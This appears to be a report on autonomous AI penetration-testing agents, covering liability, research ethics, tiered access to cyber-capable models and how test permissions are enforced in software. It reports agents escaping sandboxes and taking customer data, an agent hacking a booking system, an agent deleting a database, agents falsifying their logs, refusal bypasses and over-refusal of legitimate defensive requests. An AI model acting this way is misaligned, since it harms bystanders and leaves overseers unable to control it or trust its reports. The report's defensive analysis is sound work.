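A testing firm can add a known liability to its price or insure against it, but an uncertain one is harder to manage. Suppose 500 plant nurseries buy from the wholesaler, and each would lose $8,000 if its seed arrived late. If only the wholesaler can claim, the average liability per test with the filter is $400. If the nurseries can claim too, it is $4,400, which might be more than the firm's profit on the job. A cautious firm or insurer may assume the higher figure.

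XBOW and others sold tests of live systems while nearly all of these questions were open. They could do so partly because a contract makes the cost of damaging the customer's own system fairly predictable. That contract can't limit what third parties may claim, so the testing firm has a strong financial reason to keep its agent within the agreed scope, though much less reason to keep it in a sandbox.

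Uncertainty can also make companies less careful. Axios reports that a user in Australia asked an agent to get a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Few people would sue over a missed class. Developers have less reason to spend on containment if they expect most victims to stay silent or to struggle to prove a loss that courts will compensate.

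Clearer liability might therefore have led OpenAI and Anthropic to check their test environments more carefully before the accidents of 2026. It was not needed to make them use sandboxes, because both already believed that their agents were contained.

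## Is it ethical to build, publish and run tools that attack on their own?

A lawful test can still wrong somebody. Larkfield's owner can authorise an attack on the shop's database, but the customers whose addresses are in it have not agreed to the attack. A researcher can usually publish an attack tool legally, and criminals can then download it. An operator can start an agent and later find that it carried out an attack no human chose. The ethics of these tools therefore depend on what testers owe to bystanders, who gets the tools, and who is responsible for what the tools do.

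### People who never agreed to the test

Security researchers usually start with *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. It sets out four principles that adapt the ethics of medical research to research on computers. The report is meant for researchers, but commercial tests raise the same questions. Suppose an agent attacks Larkfield's live shop with the owner's permission, finds the flaw in the search box, and copies 5,000 customer records to prove it.

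Respect for persons means letting people decide what happens to them, even if they are not the subject of the research and are only affected indirectly. Normally this requires informed consent. One member of a group can't consent for the others, so the owner's signature doesn't count as the customers' agreement. But it would be impractical for Larkfield to ask every customer before every test. *The Menlo Report* lets an ethics board waive consent if the risk is minimal, people's rights and welfare don't suffer, the work would otherwise be impracticable, and the researchers inform people afterwards where appropriate. It also allows a platform's owner to consent on behalf of its users in some cases. Larkfield could reasonably do so for an agent that reads one record to confirm the flaw, but copying 5,000 addresses poses more than a minimal risk.

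Beneficence means weighing likely harm against likely benefit to society, not to the tester. Customers benefit when the search box is repaired, but one record is enough to prove that it needs repair. The other 4,999 add almost nothing to the proof and would greatly increase the harm if the agent's logs leaked. XBOW's *Ethical Considerations in AI-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) recommends using test accounts and invented data where possible, redacting evidence, and setting fixed dates for deletion. These precautions are sensible, although XBOW sells such tests and has an interest in making their risks look manageable.

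Justice concerns who bears the burdens and who gets the benefits. It seems fair for Larkfield's customers to bear some risk to their privacy, because they also get a safer shop. It would be less fair if the testing company kept the customers' records to train an agent that it sells to others. Respect for law and public interest requires testers to obey the law, be open about their methods and take responsibility for the results. If the copied records leaked, Larkfield and its testers would have a duty to tell the customers honestly what happened.

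On these principles, an owner's permission can justify an ordinary live test without each customer's consent, provided the agent takes no more data than it needs to prove a flaw exists. A test without the owner's clear permission is much harder to defend. In March 2026 the security company CodeWall described how its agent attacked Lilli, an AI assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey had built for its staff. The agent had suggested McKinsey as a target, citing the firm's public policy on reporting flaws. It ran without human involvement, and within two hours it could read and change the entire live database. According to the OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026), it gained access to 46.5 million employee chat messages. McKinsey repaired the flaw, and no client data was compromised.

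CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the company believes McKinsey's policy "counts as explicit authorization to test". It is unclear whether the policy covered Lilli. Even if it did, the employees who wrote those messages had no say, and nobody at McKinsey had a chance to set limits that would protect them.

### Who should get the tool?

Attack agents are dual-use, meaning they can serve good or harmful purposes. An agent that finds the flaw in Larkfield's search box for the owner can also find it for a thief. Researchers who build these agents must decide how much to publish, and they have made very different choices.

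Fang, Bindu and colleagues withheld the most. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024) describes their general method but omits the detailed steps, because they judged that releasing them publicly would do more harm than good. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) studies flaws that were already public. OpenAI, whose GPT-4 model powered the successful agent, asked the researchers not to publish their prompts, so they offered them only on request.

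*Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) tested general-purpose coding agents on deliberately vulnerable containers. It released the test code, the result of every attempt and a few edited records of the agents' work, but withheld the full logs, which would have given readers an unnecessary collection of working attacks.

Lin and colleagues published the code of ARTEMIS, the agent that came second in the university trial. They argue that defenders need affordable tools, that regulators need evidence, and that other scientists must be able to reproduce the work. They also argue that the release adds little risk because similar tools exist and are easy to make. Their own results weaken this argument. Two rival agents refused to attack the university network, but ARTEMIS, which used the same underlying models, never refused. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the software and prompts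 around the model, so the published code includes a way past the models' refusals. Even if each release adds only a little risk, the total from many research teams may not be small.

Agents also don't fit the older compromise between secrecy and openness, in which a researcher who writes an exploit for one flaw warns the software's maker and publishes after the repair. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, point out that this hardly works for a general-purpose agent, because it doesn't rely on a single flaw that can be repaired. A published agent can also become more dangerous without any change to its code. Cochise, a research tool, became 16 to 25 times more successful with newer language models.

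*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, updated 2026) examined 54 papers that present autonomous attack agents. Only two said that better models would also make misuse worse. Researchers released code for 21 of the papers and included attack prompts in another six. Only four teams said they had withheld or restricted their code for security reasons, and 23 papers did not mention release.

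Of the 54 papers, 31 acknowledged dual use, but only eight reported a concrete step against misuse, such as restricting access or telling defenders how to counter AI attackers. By contrast, 49 described how the researchers kept their own experiments safe. Nine teams had bypassed a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's maker. Happe and Cito could judge only what researchers wrote down, so some teams may have done more.

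### Conference and university review

Conferences have started to demand more attention to ethics. From 2026, every paper submitted to USENIX Security, a leading conference, must include an analysis of how the work affects different groups of people, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*. Authors must also list the steps they took against harm or state which harms remain. Happe and Cito compared the rules of six conferences. All six can reject a paper on ethical grounds, but two give authors only a sentence or two of guidance. Only 20 of the 54 papers had the separate ethics section that USENIX Security now requires. The new rules will probably lead to more such sections, but authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing a danger without reducing it.

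USENIX Security also pushes authors towards release. Its open science policy requires authors to share their code and data publicly or have their paper rejected, according to secartifacts' *Ethics and open science policy*. USENIX's 2026 call for papers is less strict and lets authors who can't share something explain why. A team can therefore still withhold a dangerous agent, but it must justify this because release is the default.

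University ethics boards, known in the United States as institutional review boards, usually ask whether a study has human subjects. A study of an agent that attacks empty machines in a laboratory has none, so a board may never see the proposal. *The Menlo Report* suggests asking instead whether the work could harm people. It also warns that boards often lack the technical knowledge to recognise a risky computer experiment.

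Happe and Cito found nine papers that might have needed ethics review but did not mention any. In four of them, the agent attacked a dedicated test system over the public internet, where a mistake could have affected strangers. The trial by Lin and colleagues did have a review board's approval, but the consent they describe came from the professionals whose screens they recorded, not from the people who used the university's machines.

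Happe and Cito recommend a review whenever an agent reaches its target over the public internet. That is a reasonable minimum after the break-ins of 2026, but it would not cover an agent whose operators wrongly believe it is offline.

### Who answers for what the agent did?

In November 2026 WorkOS, which provides infrastructure for software developers, explained how customer records were taken from one of its internal sales tools. A researcher had come forward and said an agent was responsible. The researcher had been running benchmark tests with ARTEX, an open-source attack tool, and the agent had left its sandbox, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026). If that account is right, the researcher didn't choose WorkOS as a target or know about the attack at the time.

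Philosophers traditionally hold people responsible for an act only if they acted freely and understood what they were doing. The researcher seems not to have understood what they were doing. But Happe and colleagues argue that people who delegate a task remain responsible for the foreseeable actions of whatever they delegate it to. The researcher could not have predicted an attack on WorkOS specifically, but after the summer's break-ins, some kind of escape was foreseeable.

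Not being able to follow the agent is also a weak excuse, because the operator usually made it hard to follow by choosing how many sub-agents to run, how fast, for how long, and whether to read the logs. An operator who could have arranged to understand the agent's actions is partly to blame for not understanding them. Much less blame would fall on an operator who set sound limits, watched the run, and met a problem that no competent person would have expected.

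The toolmaker may share the responsibility. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed that everyone who contributes causally to a harm should by default bear full responsibility for it, whether or not they intended it. Happe and colleagues test this idea by imagining a developer who builds an agent with the best available safeguards, and a user who later connects it to a stronger model that gets around the safeguards in a way nobody could have anticipated. Blaming the developer for that seems unfair. But the developer is not fully excused, because anyone who publishes an agent with a model that users can replace knows that stronger models will follow, and can at least warn users that the safeguards may stop working.

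Supervision makes it fairer to hold the operator responsible, but only if the supervisor understands what is happening and can stop it in time. The supervisors in the university trial were computer science students with security experience. The university's IT staff trained them, and they had a definition of forbidden actions. Such preparation would not have saved the PocketOS database, because an agent deleted it in nine seconds. If an action can't be undone, a person has to approve the command before it runs.

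Approval can also become a formality. Happe and colleagues warn that people who rely heavily on AI tend to accept its suggestions and may lose the skill to question them. An operator who has to approve 17,000 actions will soon stop reading them. It makes more sense to require approval only for the few steps that could hurt someone, such as contacting a new address or copying personal data.

Even a daily check of the agent's outgoing traffic could have prevented most of the harm at WorkOS, because the agent first got into the sales tool on 25 October and did not take records in bulk until 30 October. WorkOS has acknowledged four gaps in its own security that let the agent in, but those gaps do not excuse the failure to watch it.

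### Attackers ask no permission

Critics of confinement can make a serious moral argument that rules about permission restrain only people who obey them. Criminals can run the same agents against anyone. People whose data is at risk have no say in an unauthorised test, but they also have no say when a criminal exploits a flaw that nobody honest has looked for. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw in Lilli for more than two years. Many McKinsey employees would presumably have preferred CodeWall to find it rather than a thief.

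The argument is even stronger for organisations that can't pay for testing. *Hackers or Hallucinators* (2026), a review of research on automated testing, argues against avoiding the subject, because smaller organisations lack the resources to test their systems while attackers keep improving. *PentestChain* (2026) describes an agent that uses free language-model services so that these organisations can test their own systems at almost no cost.

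But most of this defensive work can be done without an exception to the rule of permission. Larkfield's owner can already let an agent attack the shop. *PentestChain* was tested only on its developers' own isolated machines, and it will not start without a list of approved targets. Software that anyone can download is even easier to test, because a researcher can attack a copy at home. Finding security flaws in the Firefox browser, for example, does not require breaking into a stranger's computer. Mozilla fixed 423 of these flaws in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Happe and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of the fixes in a single release.

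This reply doesn't cover a system like Lilli, which outsiders can't copy, if its owner neither tests it properly nor invites others to. An uninvited test might do some good there, but an outsider can't know how fragile the system is or whose data the agent will find. The owner also can't tell a well-meaning intruder from a thief during the attack. And a rule that lets CodeWall attack on its own judgement would let every other company with an agent and a product to advertise do the same. Persuading more owners to invite tests would bring much of the benefit without those risks.

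### Do published tools help attackers or defenders more?

*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), by Fang, Bindu and other researchers, says it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more from such agents. Evidence of misuse has grown quickly since then. ARTEX, an autonomous penetration testing framework, became public in July 2026, according to Marchive's *Test d'intrusion* (2026). By August, attackers had begun using it against targets that included government, healthcare, energy and defence organisations, according to an FBI notice described in gHale's *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (2026). CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) reports a campaign against financial institutions in which the attackers stole data.

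Withdrawing a tool after its release does little to stop its spread. The creator of ARTEX removed the code from GitHub, but people still share it widely, according to Developpez.com's *ARTEX*. In November the security company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version of its own agent, CyberStrikeAI, after attackers abused it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026) reports that independent copies remain available.

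Built-in limits don't stop criminals. Resecurity's *When AI Becomes the Attacker* describes T3MP3ST, an agent that is built not to contact public machines outside its assigned target. That limit helps honest testers, but an attacker can delete it because the code is open source.

There is less evidence on the defenders' side. Mozilla's results show that AI can help defenders enormously, but they came from a model with restricted access, not from a published attack agent. cURL, a networking tool used on billions of devices, has had a mixed experience. The share of its security reports that were valid fell from a long-term rate of about 15% to 5% in 2025, as people sent in flaws that AI had invented. The project stopped paying for reports in early 2026. The reports have since improved so much that its maintainers spend hours a day on good ones.

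Happe and colleagues conclude that attackers gain more in the short term, mainly because launching an attack now takes little effort, while checking reports and repairing systems still takes skilled people a long time. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured the gains to both attackers and defenders. Successful attacks leave victims and lead to FBI notices, but prevented break-ins usually leave no public record, so counting incidents will make published tools look worse than they are. The ARTEX cases also don't show how many of the attackers would have managed with another tool.

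The evidence is incomplete, and a researcher can release a withheld tool later but can't recall a published one. That favours publishing the results and advice for defenders first, and sharing the code only with people who can show what they intend to test. Restricting the code has real drawbacks for small organisations that would have used a free tool honestly, and for scientists who want to check the work. But ARTEX went from public release to use in attacks within about a month, which left defenders very little time to prepare.

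## Who is allowed to use the most capable models for security testing?

AI companies limit access to their strongest models according to who wants them and why. The public gets versions that refuse or filter many attack requests, while people who pass checks on their identity and work get versions with fewer limits. By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ran programmes of this kind. A penetration tester can therefore have a client's full permission to attack a system but lack the AI company's permission to use its best model for the job.

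### Why companies check people as well as requests

Public models are trained to refuse some requests, and separate programs called classifiers look for signs of hacking in the rest. Anthropic says that on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results. If they flag potentially dangerous hacking, the older Opus 4.8 may take over. An agent testing Larkfield's shop could trigger the switch by opening a malicious file on the server, even if its operator had typed nothing suspicious.

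These safeguards can be the only difference between a public product and a restricted one. Claude Fable 5.2, which is public, uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

A filter can't tell from a request whether the user has a contract to do security testing. A question about how malware survives a restart may come from someone removing it or someone spreading it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) treats this missing information about the user's role as a basic limit on filtering. It also cites a study in which agents could be led to treat a harmful request as legitimate security testing. Accepting every claim of permission would help criminals, while rejecting them all would turn away honest testers. Checking the user's identity solves part of this problem, but it doesn't establish that the system's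 owner has agreed to a test.

### Anthropic's programmes

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to run penetration tests and to find and repair flaws in their own software and open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

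In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, many of them suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Few small testing firms could have met that standard.

The American government soon restricted access as well. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that on 12 June the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations with the government's approval.

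Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access, and security teams have been able to apply for one of them since 6 October. Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development for up to 75 people in an organisation. Specialized Access lets up to 25 people test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government. Glasswing members are moving to this tier.

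Every tier bans denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. The ban applies even when the system's owner consents, so if Larkfield hired a tester to flood its website and see whether it stayed up, the tester would need another tool.

### OpenAI's tiers and its "Critical" rating

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists three levels of access as of June 2026: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing and other specialised work. In August OpenAI reorganised access into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from leading models.

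Blue access removed the separate filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, while Red access provided GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. OpenAI compared them on requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits and bypassing a login. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that ordinary Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, Sol with Blue access 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference because the model itself still refused. OpenAI gives "pentesting production systems" as an example of what Sol would refuse even with Blue access, so that tier was of little use to someone attacking Larkfield's live shop.

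OpenAI's next major model, Astra, was the first it rated "Critical" for hacking ability, the level for models that can attack well-protected systems largely by themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. Astra also combined several operating-system flaws to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account.

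The rating required stronger safeguards, but OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating. The release included monitoring that can stop an agent in the middle of a task, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and the earlier announcement. OpenAI warned that this monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate defensive work.

By the end of November, OpenAI's scheme required a higher level of approval for the newest models. According to the company, an organisation needs Red approval to use GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals, and a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. In August, Blue access was enough to remove the filters from its best public model.

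Under OpenAI's trusted-access terms, the customer must also cover the cost, with no contractual cap, if someone uses its approved access in breach of the terms and an outsider claims damages from OpenAI. The terms ban unauthorised access, so a testing firm whose agent strayed into the seed wholesaler's computers might have to pay OpenAI's legal bill as well as its own.

OpenAI advises even approved users to confine their agents to controlled environments for security work, without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet. Firms can't fully follow that advice in a live penetration test, so a cautious firm has another reason to stay in a sandbox.

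### Google's programme and the terms in December 2026

In July 2026, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model restricted to governments and trusted partners. In September, it launched the Fairwind Program with the model's successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. More than 650 partners had joined by the launch, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). Permitted work includes authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis, for defence or academic research. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

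| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for penetration testing | Red Team Access | Daybreak Red | Fairwind |
| Who qualifies | Testing firms and in-house attack teams | Approved businesses | Governments, critical infrastructure and major technology platforms have priority |
| What individuals can apply for | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue | No individual scheme listed |
| Records | Anthropic keeps data for monitoring, by default for 30 days with Mythos models | OpenAI monitors use; approval doesn't bring an exemption from data retention | Partners must track their employees' access and use |
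| Customers | A service for clients needs separate approval | Customers may not share the access | Partners may not share or sell access |

### How well the gates held

Outsiders got around the first of these access restrictions on the day it took effect. A small group from a private online channel reached Mythos Preview on 7 April through an Anthropic contractor's environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. On 23 April Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group still had access but was not using the model for attacks. Its members had reportedly asked for simple things such as websites (Tom's Hardware, *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*). Their restraint prevented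 harm, since a group with worse intentions would have had about two weeks to use the model.

Anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model. Nobody checks the user's identity or reads the logs, and an attacker can retrain the copy so that it stops refusing requests. The restricted programmes can therefore hold back attackers only while restricted models are clearly better than open ones. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse.

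### What the filters cost defenders

Hugging Face staff investigating the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents first asked leading commercial models to analyse the log of the intruder's actions. The requests included large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part" of the work.

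The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the login details in it, inside the company, which would be an advantage even if commercial filters never made a mistake. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an attack, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

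Anthropic's Defense Access now covers this kind of investigation, and the company aims to decide on applications within two days. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, so a victim would in practice need approval before an attack began.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, including 43.8% of those about system hardening, which means making a machine harder to attack, and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others.

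Telling models that the user had permission seemed to make them refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. People may mention their permission mainly when asking for something risky, which could explain part of the gap. But when the researchers removed the mention of permission, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. They suspect that models had learned to treat such claims as a trick, because attackers make them too.

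These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because the three models date from 2024 and the researchers counted vague or evasive answers as refusals. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. That rate is much higher, but it comes from benchmark questions rather than a security team's daily work. Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still be wrongly refused at times, but nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for the models of December 2026, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

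### Buying time or picking winners?

The companies mainly argue that a head start lets defenders repair flaws before attackers can find them. Flynn, Google's vice-president for security and privacy, calls this an "adaptation window". Before the programmes began, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed giving defenders better access to AI than attackers have, but it left open how companies should decide who counts as a defender.

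Glasswing's first partners used their head start to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone patches it and users install the patch, and Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching flaws is now the slow part. If open models catch up before that work is done, attackers could use them to find and exploit the flaws that remain.

Critics object that a few companies now decide who can defend themselves properly. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new competitive advantage for security firms. A model's refusal delays a defender but not an attacker who has an unrestricted model. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a security vendor, calls this delay the "safety penalty".

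After the July break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, made the broadest case for access, arguing that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. He called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Delangue has a commercial interest in openness because his company hosts open models. But the incident supports part of his argument, since keeping outsiders away from a model does not protect anyone from its developer's mistakes.

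The same incident is weaker evidence that attackers benefit from open models. The agents were running on OpenAI's closed models, although Hugging Face thought the intruder might have used an open one when it first described the imbalance between attacker and defender.

The developers agree with Delangue that many more defenders need access, but they want to check those defenders first. In its August announcement, OpenAI wrote that wider access for defenders was crucial, but that models with reduced safeguards still carried extra risks from misuse and from the model's own behaviour. Anthropic argued in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. It said it could not yet offer the tools to everyone because no developer, to its knowledge, had built safeguards that were strong and precise enough.

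That is a good reason to give the makers of widely used software early access, because one repair to a browser protects everyone who installs it. It is a weaker reason to make penetration testers wait longer for access. The flaw in Larkfield's search box is in the shop's own code, so no Glasswing partner will find it while checking an operating system, and Larkfield has to rely on the testers it can afford to hire.

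### Small firms and university laboratories

Suppose Larkfield hires a two-person testing firm that wants Red Team Access to Claude. The firm can qualify with a recognised testing accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Otherwise, it must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and provide evidence of a job from the past 12 months.

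Approval would cover only the firm's own systems. To test Larkfield, the firm would need a second approval, for a service in which its staff review the results and Larkfield never uses the model directly. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications in two weeks and service applications in one, but says high demand is delaying Red Team decisions. It does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model themselves, so a company that wants to sell a self-service testing agent must use the public version or another supplier's model.

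OpenAI lets approved organisations test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but it sends organisations with customer-facing services to a separate partner programme.

A lone academic can't apply to Anthropic or Google for the access meant for penetration testing. A university can apply to Anthropic as an organisation, and published research counts as evidence of a team's skill. But Anthropic describes Red Team Access as being for groups whose core work is offensive security, so it is unclear whether a computer science laboratory with one project on attack agents would be accepted. Google explicitly permits academic research but gives priority to governments and critical infrastructure.

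Experiments on restricted models are also harder to repeat. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, after which nobody outside the company will be able to rerun a study that used it through the API. An open-weight model stays the same for as long as someone keeps a copy, which makes it the obvious choice for a researcher who needs hundreds of identical trials, although the results may understate what the strongest models can do. Government evaluators have better access. OpenAI says it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to AISI and its American counterpart for testing. The public therefore depends mainly on governments and developers for evidence about the most capable models.

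A small firm that fails the checks can still use an open model to test Larkfield with the owner's permission. The firm would keep the shop's data on its own computers, but no AI company would be watching for an agent that starts attacking the wrong machine.

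## How is permission written down and enforced when the tester is a program?

A testing firm that uses an agent needs much the same contract as before, but it has to turn most of the clauses into software. Hanstock argues that penetration testers have handled most of the risks for three decades. With an agent, however, every decision once left to a tester's judgement needs a coded rule. If a clause has no matching rule, the system's owner can sue over a breach but has no protection while the agent is running.

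Two standards set out such rules. The *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026) from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, covers how the tools should operate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (2026) mainly covers whether customers can rely on the results, but it also has detailed rules on permission and stopping. The table combines their main requirements with Hanstock's examples.

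| What a human tester would do | Contract clause | Technical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop once a flaw is proved | The agent may prove a flaw but needs approval to go further | The software ends that line of attack when a check confirms the flaw |
| Slow down when the target struggles | A maximum rate of requests, permitted hours and conditions for pausing | A rate limiter, and an automatic pause if the target stops responding properly |
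| Stay in scope | Lists of permitted and excluded systems | A filter that checks every outgoing request and blocks unlisted addresses |
| Protect personal data | What the agent may read, copy and keep, and when the firm must delete it | Masking before data reaches a model or a log, and automatic deletion |
| Clean up | The firm removes whatever the test created or hands it to a named person | A running list of new accounts, files and connections |
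| Keep records | The owner receives a full record of the test | A log that the agent can't alter |

The rule about stopping is probably the hardest to code, because somebody has to define in advance what counts as proof of a flaw. For the flaw in Larkfield's search box, proof could mean getting the database to return its version number, which reveals nothing about customers. But an agent that always stops there will never test whether an intruder could get from the website to the payroll computer, so the owner has to decide how far the agent may follow each kind of flaw.

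### One test from start to finish

Suppose Larkfield's owner hires a firm to run its agent against the live shop on a Sunday night. The firm first checks that its customer controls the shop, since otherwise anyone could enter a competitor's address and have it attacked. Shah argues that the testing tool should enforce this check and never just take the customer's word. Firms commonly have the customer publish a code on the website. This shows that the customer controls the site, but not that they have the authority to permit an attack on it, so the firm also needs a signature.

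Under the Cloud Security Alliance standard, the signed permission must state who is giving it, its legal basis, and the systems and period it covers. It must also cover emergency contacts, the addresses the agent will attack from, any permission needed from hosting companies, limits on data, and whether the owner's security staff know about the test. If an item doesn't apply, the parties must say so instead of leaving it out, which makes it harder to overlook a hosting company's permission.

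The document must also identify the agent and give Larkfield a way to verify that identity. Hanstock warns that a criminal could otherwise pass off an attack as part of the test. Customers might detect a human impostor from their voice or invoices, but they deal with an agent mostly through a dashboard.

Larkfield's owner excludes the payroll database, the payment firm and the page where customers delete their accounts. Excluding the deletion page matters because an agent that tries every button on a website may delete an account. XBOW's *Engineering the Impossible* describes how its customers can block individual pages, or let the agent use a page to log in but not attack it. XBOW then converts these restrictions into a format that software can read. Sprocket Security's *Safety Framework for Autonomous Offensive Security Agents* recommends testing the scope filter on known out-of-scope targets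 before the agent starts.

During the test, everything the agent sends passes through a proxy, a program between the agent and the internet. To reach a website by name, a computer must first look up its numerical address. XBOW's proxy blocks lookups for names outside the agreed list, so the connection never begins. XBOW fixes the list at launch and says the agent can't extend it.

This proxy controls only what the agent's own computer sends. If the agent takes over Larkfield's web server, it could run commands there that make the server contact other machines. OWASP therefore has a separate requirement for movement within a network. Larkfield can also restrict the server's outgoing connections for the night.

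The agent could also delete the customer table without leaving the permitted server. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance advised vendors to block a list of destructive commands. OWASP instead requires a list of permitted actions, which software outside the model enforces. That is safer because nobody has to think of every harmful command in advance, but it may prevent the agent from trying some unusual attacks that a criminal would try.

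Suppose the agent finds the seed wholesaler's password on the server. Finding exposed passwords is part of the agent's job, but using this one would give it access to the systems of a company that never agreed to a test. The Hacker News' *The Harness Is the Hard Part of Agentic Pentesting* (2026), a promotional article for Pentera's testing product, recommends using code outside the model to control which passwords the agent may use. Here, that code would let the agent report the password but not try it.

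A person has to approve the riskier steps. XBOW's *Legal Boundaries of AI Penetration Testing* recommends a mandatory review before the agent gains higher privileges, moves to another machine, opens sensitive data or interacts with a production system. Taken literally, the last item would cover every action in a live test, so Larkfield and the firm need a narrower list.

The Cloud Security Alliance standard classifies tests by the least reversible action they allow: reading only, making reversible changes, or making irreversible changes. When an agent chains several steps, the worst action it could reach determines the safeguards, which must be in place before the first step. Reading a settings file is harmless by itself, but the file may contain an administrator's password, and an agent allowed to use that password could delete the database. OWASP requires a safe default when an approval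 request times out, so the agent can't treat a missing reply as approval.

Larkfield's owner must be able to stop the test without going through the firm. The Cloud Security Alliance standard requires the stop to work independently of the agent's decisions and within a declared time. If that time is five seconds and eight sub-agents are each sending ten requests a second, Larkfield could receive another 400 requests after its owner presses the button. The firm should therefore choose the rate limit and the stopping time together.

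Stopping the agent must also cancel waiting tasks and work passed to other agents, where technically possible. If monitoring or logging fails, the agent must suspend its attack. For a certified tool, an independent evaluator must test each stop channel from end to end, because having a stop button doesn't prove that it works.

On Monday the firm reviews the log. For the stronger kinds of certified result, the agent must not have sole control of this log. This is sensible because METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their logs. A missing entry doesn't count as evidence that nothing happened.

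For every login, session and connection that the test created, staff then record whether someone removed it, whether it has expired, or who is keeping it and until when. Someone should also repeat the attack for each reported flaw without relying on the agent's description of it. As Hanstock points out, an agent may take a different route each time, so a developer may be unable to follow the steps in its report.

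### Why an instruction is weaker than a block

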